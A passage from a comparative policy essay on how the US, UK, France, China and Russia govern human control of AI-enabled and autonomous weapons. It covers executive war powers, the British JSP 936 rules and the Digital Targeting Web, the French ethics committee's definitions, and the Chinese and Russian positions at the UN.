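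A separate clause requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, including its work as a subcontractor. They can grant exceptions of up to a year, which the clause requires them to report to two White House advisers within 30 days, but not to Congress. The clause does not require them to show that a company might sabotage anything, so the government can drop a supplier without using the contested supply-chain statutes. A company could still sue if it believed the government had dropped it because of its speech.

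*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* includes separate assessments by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Nguyen, a former AI official at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do. Trump forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which does not answer Amodei's complaint that some dangerous surveillance may be lawful. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

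The dispute also shows how Trump uses the phrase "constitutional chain of command". In February he wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief and the leaders he appoints, which leaves suppliers no say. But one of the restrictions the Pentagon wanted to remove would have kept Claude from conducting lethal autonomous warfare. The Trump administration thus invoked the Constitution to oppose a limit on autonomous weapons, whereas German critics of these weapons appeal to their constitution to support one. The administration's argument lets the executive decide how much autonomy to allow but gives it no reason to allow less.

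The argument from command is weak against Congress, which has its own constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces. Even Hegseth demanded access only for lawful purposes, and Congress can change what is lawful. Nguyen therefore wants Congress to write the revised rules on autonomous weapons and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. A law could bind the president and apply to every supplier's models, and companies could not agree to drop it to win a contract.

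Anthropic argued in San Francisco that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin rejected that claim because the company had mentioned the procurement statutes and Congress's control of spending only in passing. It was the only claim Anthropic lost outright. A better-prepared challenge might succeed against a similar ban, but it could not create a rule on autonomous weapons that Congress has not written.

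## Executive war powers in the United Kingdom and France

The British and French parliaments could pass laws on autonomous weapons, as Congress could, but they have even less say than Congress over when their governments fight. Both countries have nuclear weapons and often use force abroad, and their executives can order attacks without asking parliament first.

### The British prerogative

British ministers send forces into action under the royal prerogative, powers that once belonged to the monarch and that ministers now exercise in the monarch's name. No statute requires them to seek Parliament's approval. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent, so Parliament renews the law on military discipline every five years. A government with a majority gets the renewal easily, and the vote does not approve or reject any particular war.

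Since 2003, when Tony Blair let the House of Commons vote on invading Iraq, a convention has developed that MPs should be able to debate a military operation before it starts. The Cabinet Manual of 2011, the government's guide to constitutional practice, acknowledged the convention but made an exception for emergencies. In August 2013 David Cameron lost a vote on striking Syria by 285 to 272 and called off the strikes. But Theresa May ordered strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018 without a vote, and Rishi Sunak did the same against the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024. The government had refused in 2016 to turn the convention into law, partly to keep such decisions out of court. Judges will not enforce the convention, since the Supreme Court held in *Miller* (2017) that policing political conventions is not their role.

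The convention is hard to apply to drones. The Cabinet Manual describes it as applying before "troops" are committed, and a crew that flies an aircraft from another country has arguably not been deployed. In August 2015 an RAF Reaper killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria, although the Commons had voted only for strikes in Iraq. Cameron told MPs seventeen days later and justified the attack as self-defence. He did not need an argument about "hostilities" like the one American lawyers have made, because the convention's exceptions were broad enough to cover the strike.

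The remaining check is ministerial accountability, which applies after an attack and depends on MPs finding out enough about it. Ministers must explain their decisions to Parliament, select committees can question them, and the Commons can bring a government down. The Ministry of Defence writes the rules under which a British weapon may pick its targets, and nobody outside the government has to agree to them.

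### JSP 936 and who has to sign

The current rules derive from the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), a policy statement whose reasoning is largely practical. The ministry warned that ignoring the problems AI raises risked "losing public consent" and undermining its ability to operate. It also wanted the policy to enable new tools rather than constrain them. It did not promise that a person would supervise every attack as it happened, citing the example of a ship that must shoot down hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react.

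In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the policy into instructions for its staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. It applies to AI projects from personnel software to weapons, including decision-support software, which the American directive leaves out. It continues to apply once the forces are using a system. It does not list forbidden systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job rather than what the job is, and expects that developers could adapt most concepts to comply.

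Suppose the Army wants software that watches drone video and lists enemy rocket launchers for a brigade's staff to strike. The project team must take legal advice at the start and identify everyone the software could affect. It then rates the ethical risk by combining how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. If the risk is minor or moderate, the Army can approve the project itself or delegate the decision further down. A major risk goes to a defence-wide committee, such as the one that approves large investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, and reach ministers only "by exception".

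The level of approval depends on the risk rating after safeguards, assuming they work as intended. If the software sometimes lists farm machinery as launchers, the team might rate the risk severe, then require staff to confirm each launcher from another source, lower the rating to moderate and keep the approval inside the Army. The lower rating is reasonable if staff do check, but in a busy headquarters they may not. The people who want the software also make the judgment that spares them a more senior review. The ministry singles out AI that contributes to physical attacks for "special attention", but it seems to require central referral only when the risk rating is already high.

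An elected politician will therefore seldom personally approve a British AI weapon. This is less odd in Britain than it would be elsewhere, because the courts have treated an official's decision as the minister's own since the *Carltona* case of 1943, and the minister answers for it in Parliament. The ministry relies on the same idea when it says that senior leaders' records of risk decisions give assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament". But a minister who never saw the decision can assure MPs only that officials followed the procedure.

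Some of the British requirements are stricter than those of other countries. For every agreed context of use, the team must set out where people exercise control and who is responsible, and it must review both if the context changes. This rule would apply if a commander wanted to switch a drone to a mode without an operator's veto, whereas Japan's guidelines apply only until development ends. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, the forces must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

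The ministry also counts the "targets of military action" among the people whose interests a project must assess. This comes closer to the German debate about dignity than anything in the American directive. British staff must show that the benefits of using AI outweigh its wider harms, which the ministry treats separately from the intended military effect. Under Article 1 of the German Basic Law, by contrast, no benefit can outweigh a violation of dignity.

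JSP 936 binds the ministry's staff, but the ministry can rewrite it without a vote. Its cover note describes the document as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that fall short are allowed to plan a route to compliance. According to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, each major defence organisation had appointed a senior officer responsible for AI ethics by the time of a 2025 progress report. The organisations' boards must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

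Outside scrutiny is more limited. An ethics panel of academics, industry figures and campaigners began advising the Ministry of Defence in 2021, but it had no power to make decisions, and its chair was the same second permanent secretary who approves the riskiest projects. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that in December, at their first meeting since February, members asked to meet more often. They also raised the danger that people would shape legal and ethical checks around what machines need, until human oversight became secondary. The ministry has since replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, according to *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones.

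### The Lords committee and the missing definition

Parliament's most thorough examination of AI weapons came from its unelected chamber, the House of Lords. A special committee under Lord Lisvane, a former clerk of the House of Commons, published *Proceed with Caution* in December 2023. It found that the government's practice had not lived up to its slogan, "ambitious, safe, responsible". The committee called for human control at every stage of a weapon's life, better procurement, and a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. It also told the government to give Parliament enough information and time to scrutinise its policy, and not to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

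The committee particularly criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon system. Without one, MPs could hardly check whether Britain was keeping its promise not to develop fully autonomous weapons. The committee proposed a definition close to the American one.

According to Computer Weekly's summary, the government replied in February 2024 that caution was already built into every part of its approach. It declined to adopt a definition, arguing that a narrow one could soon be out of date and might hinder international talks. Britain, France and the United States had already promised jointly in 2022 to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons.

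The worry about a narrow definition has some basis, because the phrase "specific target group" causes trouble in the American directive. But nine months later the ministry defined an autonomous system in JSP 936 as one that pursues goals set by people and can choose its own course of action without depending on human oversight. It evidently needed a definition to instruct its own engineers. The committee had wanted one so that Parliament could hold ministers to their word, but the Lords could not insist on it.

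### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain's largest plans for AI in combat are for software that finds and proposes targets. The Digital Targeting Web will link sensors, the people who decide on attacks, and weapons across all the armed forces. The government has put £1 billion towards it and promised a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027, according to a May 2026 briefing by POST, the research office that advises Parliament on science. In one example POST gives, a ship detects drones approaching a British base, and headquarters staff confirm the threat and order a jet to shoot the drones down. In another, a radar picks up a suspected tank, a reconnaissance drone confirms it, and the system matches the tank to the best weapon nearby.

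In *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Defence tells industry that the software must automatically identify targets from every available source and present them to users. One guiding principle is "Assume automation; prove trust", which means designing for machine speed while keeping a tamper-proof record of each step. The ministry also wants some rules written into the software as code so that they can be applied automatically.

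The document, which sets out what companies should build, requires people to stay in the loop, but the sentence containing this requirement is badly garbled. It describes humans as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions", which read literally would reverse the policy. The drafters almost certainly meant that the AI should augment human decisions, because in the accompanying scenario human operators validate its recommendations and check them against the rules of engagement.

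How carefully staff can validate each target depends on how many targets there are. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports that a European general wanted to identify 3,000 a day. Checking each one for five minutes would take 250 hours of work a day, or more than thirty people on eight-hour shifts. At the twenty seconds per target that +972 Magazine reported for Lavender, three people could do it. JSP 936 requires human control in both cases but sets no minimum time or number of staff, so a shortage of analysts could lead to shorter checks without any change of policy.

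One of the project managers' principles is that ethics and legalities "must accelerate tempo", according to the UK Defence Journal's report on the August paper. Legal checks sometimes have to slow an attack down, and staff who have learned to see them as a way to speed it up may find that harder to accept. Others in British defence think little will change, including a senior policymaker who told the researchers that modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. That may be true of the written policy, since the law and NATO's targeting procedure are the same, but each officer could receive many times more recommendations.

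By November the project had strong foundations but gaps in its implementation, according to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, which recommends giving the project's leaders more authority and resources. The campaign group Action on Armed Violence, by contrast, attacked the plans that month. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) connects the risk to human control with the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, MPs cannot tell whether the software makes mistakes.

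Ministerial turnover also strained accountability. During the summer of 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and John Healey resigned as defence secretary. Healey's successor, Dan Jarvis, was soon replaced by Wes Streeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). A minister who has held the post for a few weeks is formally accountable for a targeting system but knows little about how it was built.

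The new government has nonetheless moved quickly on military AI. On 24 August Burnham signed an agreement that lets Britain train its military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and on 22 September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, put planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030. They call for mandatory testing and more openness about how the forces use AI, and describe fears in Westminster of an American "kill switch" in technology that Britain depends on. The Pentagon had the same fear about Anthropic but could look for another American supplier, whereas Britain has fewer alternatives.

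### The French president and Article 35

Article 15 of France's written constitution, adopted in 1958, makes the president commander of the armed forces and chair of the main defence councils. Articles 20 and 21 place the armed forces at the government's disposal and make the prime minister responsible for national defence. In practice, however, presidents decide on operations, and a decree gives them alone the power to order a nuclear strike.

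Article 35 of the French constitution has always required parliament to authorise a declaration of war, but France no longer declares war. An amendment of July 2008 added rules for military operations abroad. The government must inform parliament within three days of the start of an operation and explain the operation's aims. Parliament may debate this information but cannot vote on it. If the operation lasts longer than four months, the government must ask parliament to authorise its extension, and the National Assembly can make the final decision if the Senate disagrees.

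The vote required by Article 35 is more binding than the British convention, because no president can skip it, but it is due only after four months. When France joined the 2018 strikes on Syria, the operation was over in one night, so no vote was required. In longer campaigns parliament has to decide with troops already in the field, and it has never refused an extension. The government can also rely on a single vote for a long time. The Assembly approved the operation in Mali by 342 votes to none in April 2013, and the government then treated the much wider Barkhane mission, which began in 2014 and covered five countries, as a continuation that needed no new vote. A drone campaign controlled from a ship could presumably run for four months before parliament had to vote on it. However, Article 35 contains no exception for attacks in which French personnel face no danger, so the government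 could not easily use the American argument to avoid the vote.

French courts have strengthened the executive's control over the armed forces. In a 2014 case about soldiers who sit on local councils, the Constitutional Council, which reviews legislation, derived a principle of "necessary free disposal of the armed forces" from the constitution's articles on the president and government. Under this principle, those who lead the state must be able to use its forces without obstruction. French advisers soon used it to argue against some weapons, although it appears to let a president choose any.

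### Where the French ethics committee draws the line

Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, said in April 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine. The following January she set up a Defence Ethics Committee of officers, lawyers, scientists and others to advise her. In an opinion finished in April 2021, the committee recommended that France renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons.

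Some of the committee's reasons resemble Germany's. It saw no assurance that such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and it thought their use would betray the values of French soldiers, including human dignity. But it also argued that they would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle of free disposal of the forces. A machine that can set its own course is no longer at the president's disposal. This is a rare case of official advisers deriving a limit on autonomous weapons directly from a constitution. The Trump administration uses a very similar idea of command against software companies but has not derived such a limit from it.

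The limit is narrow because the committee defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules, particularly those for attacking targets, beyond the framework set for it, and can act without any assessment of the situation by military command. It accepted what it called partially autonomous lethal weapons. A commander who has assessed the situation may assign these to identify, classify and attack targets within limits of time and space. The weapons must have safeguards against failure and misuse, and they may not give themselves a new mission or alter the current one without the command's approval.

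The committee accepts a machine that chooses individual targets but objects to one that sets its own limits. For example, a French officer might study reconnaissance reports, find no civilians in a valley, and send a drone to attack armoured vehicles there for the next hour. The committee would accept the drone choosing and destroying a vehicle without asking anyone, although the drone meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. It would object if the drone widened its own search area to follow the vehicles into a village, or learned in flight to attack lorries as well.

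This is open to Fersen's complaint about the German definition, since hardly any army wants a weapon that rewrites its orders. The committee advised France to continue research on autonomy, partly to defend against enemies who might use such weapons. Its conditions for the permitted weapons therefore matter more than its ban. The duty to assess the situation is substantive, because an officer who merely approves a map square has not fulfilled it. But an assessment becomes outdated, and the committee set no limit on how long a commander may rely on one. Relying on a single assessment is easy to justify for an hour in an empty valley and would be much harder to justify for a three-day patrol, yet the definitions alone do not exclude the patrol.

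The constitutional argument has the same gap. Free disposal of the forces protects the president's control over the weapon, and a drone that stays within its limits for three days remains fully under his control. The principle does not protect the people in the valley or give parliament a role. The opinion is only advice to a minister, but France's submission to the UN, as the Lieber Institute describes it, makes the same distinction between full and partial autonomy.

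### European law and European money

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies in France, but not to systems that companies sell, or armies use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Lawmakers based this exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains "the sole responsibility of each Member State". They added that international law is the more suitable framework for AI used in lethal force. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force must still follow the Act for the police version.

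France had its own constitutional reasons to want weapons excluded from the EU's AI Act. In July 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, against French objections, that European working-time rules apply to some of what soldiers do in peacetime. That December the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that it would set aside a European rule if applying it left the free disposal of the armed forces without effective protection. It found no such conflict in the case before it, which concerned the gendarmerie, but an AI Act that regulated targeting software would very likely have created one.

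The EU has more influence over projects it funds. The European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, supports joint research and development by European companies. The Lieber Institute describes meaningful human control over lethal decisions as a binding condition of its grants. The fund's regulation is slightly looser. It excludes lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. Early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

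A weapon can satisfy this wording if an operator could control it, even if the army that buys it never lets one do so. The American directive is stricter on this point, since a mode that leaves the operator out triggers the senior review even if it is never used. The phrase about strikes against humans leaves another loophole, because a company might argue that its drone attacks tanks and only incidentally the people inside them. The condition also applies only to EU-funded projects. A project funded entirely by France does not have to meet it, and Britain, which left the EU in 2020, can ignore it unless its companies want to join an EU-funded project.

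The condition still has some value because engineers have to meet it early, when adding a stop command or an operator display costs little. A manufacturer that has built those controls for a European grant will probably leave them in versions it sells elsewhere. European programmes' heavy reliance on American cloud services and software for merging sensor data may weaken this effect, and the Lieber Institute doubts how well European governments can enforce their own standard in such systems.

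### Similar executives, different answers on a treaty

In September 2025, France, Germany and 37 other states declared themselves ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons, but Britain did not. Executive war powers do not explain the difference, because both the French and British governments can start a war without a parliamentary vote. In both countries, advisers and ministries also wrote the AI rules with little help from parliament.

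If anything, the two constitutions would suggest the opposite of the governments' positions on a treaty. Under Article 55 of the French constitution, a ratified treaty ranks above ordinary statutes, and French courts can apply it. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament passes an Act. A French president who wants to keep freedom of action should therefore be more wary of a treaty than a British prime minister.

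Alliances explain more of the difference between Britain and France than executive war powers do. The Lieber Institute links Britain's caution to its close military cooperation with the United States. France values strategic autonomy, meaning the ability to act without depending on Washington, and has worked with Germany on a common proposal since 2021.

The definitions probably matter too. France already has a category of weapons it is willing to give up, and the ethics committee defined it so narrowly that a ban would rule out almost nothing the French forces plan to buy. British ministers have refused to define such a category, even for the House of Lords. They could hardly negotiate a prohibition without defining one, and once they had, other governments could check their promise not to build fully autonomous weapons.

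## Political command of the armed forces in China and Russia

British and French leaders can order an attack without a vote in parliament, but they can lose office over it. China holds no competitive national elections, and no election in Russia has seriously threatened Vladimir Putin since he first became president in 2000. Both governments still tell the UN that people must control weapons that use AI. Leaders who face no real electoral competition need their armed forces to act only on their orders, which gives them a reason to want human control that does not depend on voters or on the rights of the people a weapon might kill.

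### The party's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) traces its founding to 1927, twenty-two years before the People's Republic, and it still serves the Communist Party first. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the party commands the gun and that the gun must never command the party. Party organisations reach down to the company, and in larger units a political commissar shares leadership with the commander.

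Under Article 93 of China's constitution, the state Central Military Commission directs the armed forces, and its chairperson "assumes overall responsibility" for its work (NPC Observer's translation, *PRC Constitution (2018)*, 2023). The Communist Party has a commission of the same name with the same members, and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, chairs both. Article 94 makes the chairperson responsible to the legislature, the National People's Congress, which elected Xi to the post in March 2023 by 2,952 votes to none.

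Even formally, the National People's Congress has weak control over the chairperson of the Central Military Commission. Article 92 of the constitution requires the State Council, China's cabinet, to report its work to the Congress, but Article 94 does not require this of the chairperson. Delegates may also put formal questions to the State Council and its ministries, which must answer, but the constitution gives them no such right to question the commission.

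Article 15 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) gives the Central Military Commission (CMC) command of all the armed forces and the power to issue military regulations and decide which weapons the forces have. Article 16 adopts the "CMC Chairman responsibility system", under which the chairman, rather than a majority of the members, makes the final decision. Article 21 places the forces under party leadership, and Article 22 lists support for that leadership first among the PLA's missions, ahead of protecting sovereignty and territory. Article 23 requires the forces to obey the constitution and other laws.

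China's State Council still administers defence research and helps to manage military spending, so JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) slightly overstates the change when it says that the Central Military Commission took over a responsibility for defence that the two had shared. *China's Updated National Defense Law* (Lowsen, 2021) makes the more important point that the revision strengthened Xi's own position over an army that answers to the party and not the state. If China required a person to approve every autonomous attack, the requirement would probably come from the commission, which could also waive it.

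### Would a thinking weapon obey the party?

Chinese strategists are preparing for what they call "intelligentized" war, which Takagi (2025) explains in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* as the use of weapons systems based on AI. According to CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Chinese writers expect AI to speed up every step from gathering intelligence to attacking, and to extend war into the deep sea, outer space and the polar regions, where people cannot easily operate. In 2022 Xi called on the PLA to speed up the development of "unmanned intelligent combat forces". Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that this year the PLA's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, described the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a turning point and urged faster adoption of AI.

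Unmanned forces fit awkwardly into a system that relies on political supervision of people. A drone swarm has neither the party members nor the political officer found in an infantry company. The official answer is to keep machines out of high command. In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen describes software that has supreme command in simulated wars at a PLA college in Shijiazhuang but is confined to the laboratory. Chen links the restriction to Mao's principle that the party commands the gun, since only the Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. But he also reports that drones and robotic dogs at the front are gaining freedom to move and to fire. The principle protects the authority to start and direct a war, which the party could keep even if machines chose every individual target.

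Zhang Long, a navy writer, accepts much of this division. In *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article for the navy's official newspaper, he predicts weapon networks with a weak centre or none, which "will completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". He also insists that war must continue to serve politics and that soldiers and ordinary people still decide its outcome. A companion article is more enthusiastic and, according to a summary by the American institute that translated both, praises uncrewed systems for removing the need for command and control. A Chinese perspective published by the Stanley Center (2020), an American policy organisation, treats the change as partly unavoidable, because people must leave the fighting in cyberspace and electronic warfare to autonomous systems.

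Autonomy could even strengthen the party's hold on the armed forces. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, and a military court later sent him to prison. A machine might malfunction or be hacked, but it would not refuse such an order out of conscience or because it had friends among the protesters. A party that worries about its officers' loyalty therefore has a motive to replace some of them with machines, as well as to keep machines from acting on their own.

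The PLA's newspaper rarely uses party control as the argument for keeping humans in command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles by keyword. Explicit statements that human commanders keep the final decision or responsibility appeared in 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so most of the increase reflects greater coverage of the subject. The usual reason in these articles was the professional one that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Japan's foreign ministry argues much the same. Arguments based on the battlefield and the chain of command outnumbered those based on party control by more than twenty to one.

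Lim warns against reading too much into that ratio, because officers who defend the commander's role may also be defending themselves against political interference. The newspaper belongs to the commission and prints nothing without approval, so its articles are evidence of official policy, not of what officers think. This evidence still counts against the idea that China insists on human control only because the party fears losing its army.

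Xi has removed many of the commanders whom the newspaper calls irreplaceable. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Their removal left the commission, which once had seven members, with only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection. In October the party promoted Zhang Shengmin, the commission's only remaining general, to the Politburo, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

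Three American researchers, whose work Lim discusses, studied thousands of PLA procurement requests and concluded that the leadership may want AI to compensate for officers it considers weak and inexperienced. No Chinese document endorses this inference. Lim doubts that the substitution would work. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and software that relies on their reports would repeat the exaggeration. At the end of 2025, the commission issued disciplinary rules against "fabricated training results". Xi might make every important decision personally and still have poor control, because he would not know what his forces could do.

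### China's five criteria

China used to describe autonomous weapons more negatively. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW*, written for the 2016 Review Conference, it warned that they could not effectively distinguish soldiers from civilians and would make wars easier to start. It supported a binding protocol. *China's position on autonomous weapons* recounts that by 2018 China had proposed to define the weapons by five features. This definition removed most of the practical effect of its support for a protocol.

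China sets out its position most fully in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides these weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It proposes a treaty to prohibit weapons that have all five characteristics of the unacceptable kind.

The drone meets the criterion of lethality because it carries enough explosive to kill. A reconnaissance drone would not, however independent it was. Autonomy means that no person intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task". The drone meets this criterion if the task begins at launch. If the task includes choosing the wood and the time, a person has controlled part of it, and that alone puts the drone outside the ban.

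Next, it must be impossible to terminate the operation once it has started. Nobody can call the drone back without a radio link, but it would arguably not meet this criterion if a timer disarmed it after twenty minutes, and it certainly would not if it had a working stop command.

The weapon must also kill indiscriminately, "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The drone probably does not qualify because it selects targets by looking for people with rifles, even though it may kill a forester carrying a chainsaw by mistake. A weapon that did qualify would already be illegal, since humanitarian law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a military target.

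The last criterion is evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect. A drone whose developers froze its software before delivery does not meet this criterion, even if it is unpredictable in other ways.

The drone hunts people without supervision but still falls outside the proposed ban. It probably fails to meet two of the ban's criteria, and failing one would be enough to exclude it. An engineer could take almost any weapon out of the banned category by adding a stop command or switching off learning in flight. It is hard to imagine an army ordering a weapon it could neither aim nor stop. The French ethics committee's category of fully autonomous weapons is also narrow, but it can include weapons that are not indiscriminate.

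China's definition of acceptable weapons is much stricter. They must always remain under human control, comply with humanitarian law and allow people to suspend them "at any time". The drone over the wood does not meet this definition either, and nor would many weapons that the American directive allows. Many weapons are therefore neither acceptable nor unacceptable. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) concludes that, in China's framework, a weapon that does not meet all five criteria for unacceptable weapons may be autonomous if people have "appropriate" involvement. That is a plausible reading of how Beijing would act, but the 2022 text does not settle the question. It leaves each country to choose its own measures according to its "national situation".

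The Lieber Institute also infers that Beijing drew the line to protect weapons it is developing. China almost admits this when it objects that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It supports a binding treaty only when conditions are "ripe", meaning after states have agreed on definitions. In a *Working paper* (2025) for the CCW, China again asked states to balance military needs against humanitarian concerns and to decide by consensus.

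### "To prevent unauthorized actions"

In November 2025 the Chinese cabinet's press office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, its latest white paper on the subject. The passage on AI calls for human control of all relevant weapons systems "to prevent unauthorized actions". The aim could be to protect civilians, but the wording fits a concern with obedience at least as well. A drone would satisfy the wording as long as someone with the proper authority had sent it.

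The same passage states that human beings, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. This closely follows Mao's 1938 lectures on protracted war, though Western readers may take it for a humanitarian principle. Mao argued that people matter more than weapons, a doctrine that suited his poorly armed forces. Besides obedience, the white paper gives other reasons for human control, including human responsibility and compliance with humanitarian law.

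The different reasons lead to the same rule on nuclear weapons. Xi and President Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. In a briefing preserved by the American Presidency Project, an American official told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

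Beijing conceded little in the understanding. China's State Council Information Office describes nuclear command as highly centralised, with units carrying out the commission's orders exactly. Letting a machine launch missiles would take away the commission's most important power. The agreed sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI may still interpret radar warnings or suggest targets, and it gives neither side a way to verify the other's compliance. It still goes further than what the two governments have agreed about conventional weapons, on which they promised only to be "prudent and responsible".

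### The Russian president's command

Russia's 1993 constitution is closer to the French model than to the Chinese one, because the president commands the armed forces with no party in between. Article 87 makes the president supreme commander-in-chief. Under Article 83, the president also approves the military doctrine, appoints and dismisses the high command, and heads the Security Council.

Under Article 102 of Russia's constitution, the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, decides whether the president may use the armed forces abroad. On 22 February 2022, two days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, all 153 senators who took part voted in favour. Their resolution let the president decide the number of troops, their tasks, the area and the duration. A German government has to put nearly all of those details before the Bundestag.

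Russia's constitution also guarantees human dignity. Article 21 places it under the state's protection and declares that nothing can justify diminishing it. The wording is not limited to citizens, whereas Article 38 of China's constitution protects the personal dignity of Chinese citizens. A Russian critic of autonomous weapons could base much the same argument on Article 21 that German critics base on Article 1 of the Basic Law. But the clause evidently does little for human control, because nobody can use it against the government, and the government rejects this approach. Russia (2026) told the UN in June that it was "inappropriate" to discuss the protection of human dignity and human rights in talks on military AI.

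### Russia's concept and its list of controls

In 2022, the Russian defence ministry adopted a *Concept* for developing and using weapons that use AI. Russia cited it in a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General as evidence that its forces take humanitarian law seriously, but did not quote it. The submission itself shows more clearly what Russia means by human control.

Russia calls human control of military AI "an important constraint" and holds that people always answer for their decisions to use force. It assigns responsibility for using a weapon to the official who sets its mission and orders its use, and requires that official to understand how the weapon works. This sensible rule identifies the responsible person more clearly than the American directive, which refers generally to commanders and operators. It also suits a system of political command, because leaders can always blame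 a specific subordinate.

Russia's submission lets states choose among eight methods of control, and control need not be direct. The methods include limits on targets, area and duration, timely deactivation, testing, operator training, making the weapon more reliable, and supervising the factory and the disposal of old parts. Elsewhere in the submission, Russia asks that either a human operator or "the upper-level control system" be able to intervene and switch the weapon off. As worded, that system could be another piece of software.

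A drone that keeps searching for targets after jamming has cut its radio link, as the Russian V2U reportedly does, could therefore count as under human control. Its maker would have tested it, its crew would have passed a course, and someone would have limited its search area. Britain and the United States require several of these safeguards too, but they treat reliable manufacture as a supplement to human judgment, whereas Russia allows it to count as human control.

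Russia and Germany differ most sharply over the soldier's conscience, which German law protects even against orders. Russia argues that AI can reduce the harm caused by operators' mistakes, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Some soldiers' attitudes do lead to atrocities, and machines do not act out of revenge, but moral attitudes also stop soldiers from firing on civilians. Russia does not count the loss of this restraint as a drawback of AI.

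### The case that existing law is enough

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies to weapons with AI and that states have not agreed on what such weapons are, and it sees no convincing reason for new bans. Its 2025 submission rejected "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and similar phrases, arguing that they have no general relation to law and only politicise the talks. Russia went into the Review Conference in November 2026 still opposed to new binding rules.

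Russia is right that "meaningful human control" appears in no treaty on the law of war and that its supporters disagree about what it requires. But the treaties do not mention "human control" either, and Russia accepts that phrase. Its objection to "reliability" as a subjective, non-legal concept is even stranger, because the same papers list increased reliability first among Russia's methods of control. Russia seems to object less to the vocabulary than to letting other states judge whether its weapons meet a standard.

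Russia also denies that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience can justify a ban by themselves. Both phrases come from the Martens Clause, which protects people in war where no specific treaty rule does. Friedrich Martens, a Russian diplomat, proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Lawyers have long disputed whether the clause can make a weapon illegal without further rules, so Russia's position is defensible, but its unwillingness to write those rules makes the position less persuasive.

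Russia considers it premature to discuss restrictions until states agree on basic terms, and insists that they agree by consensus. Any state that opposes restrictions, including Russia, can therefore block them by refusing to agree to a definition. China also makes a treaty depend on definitions, though it has proposed a definition.

### Who can hold the commander to the rule

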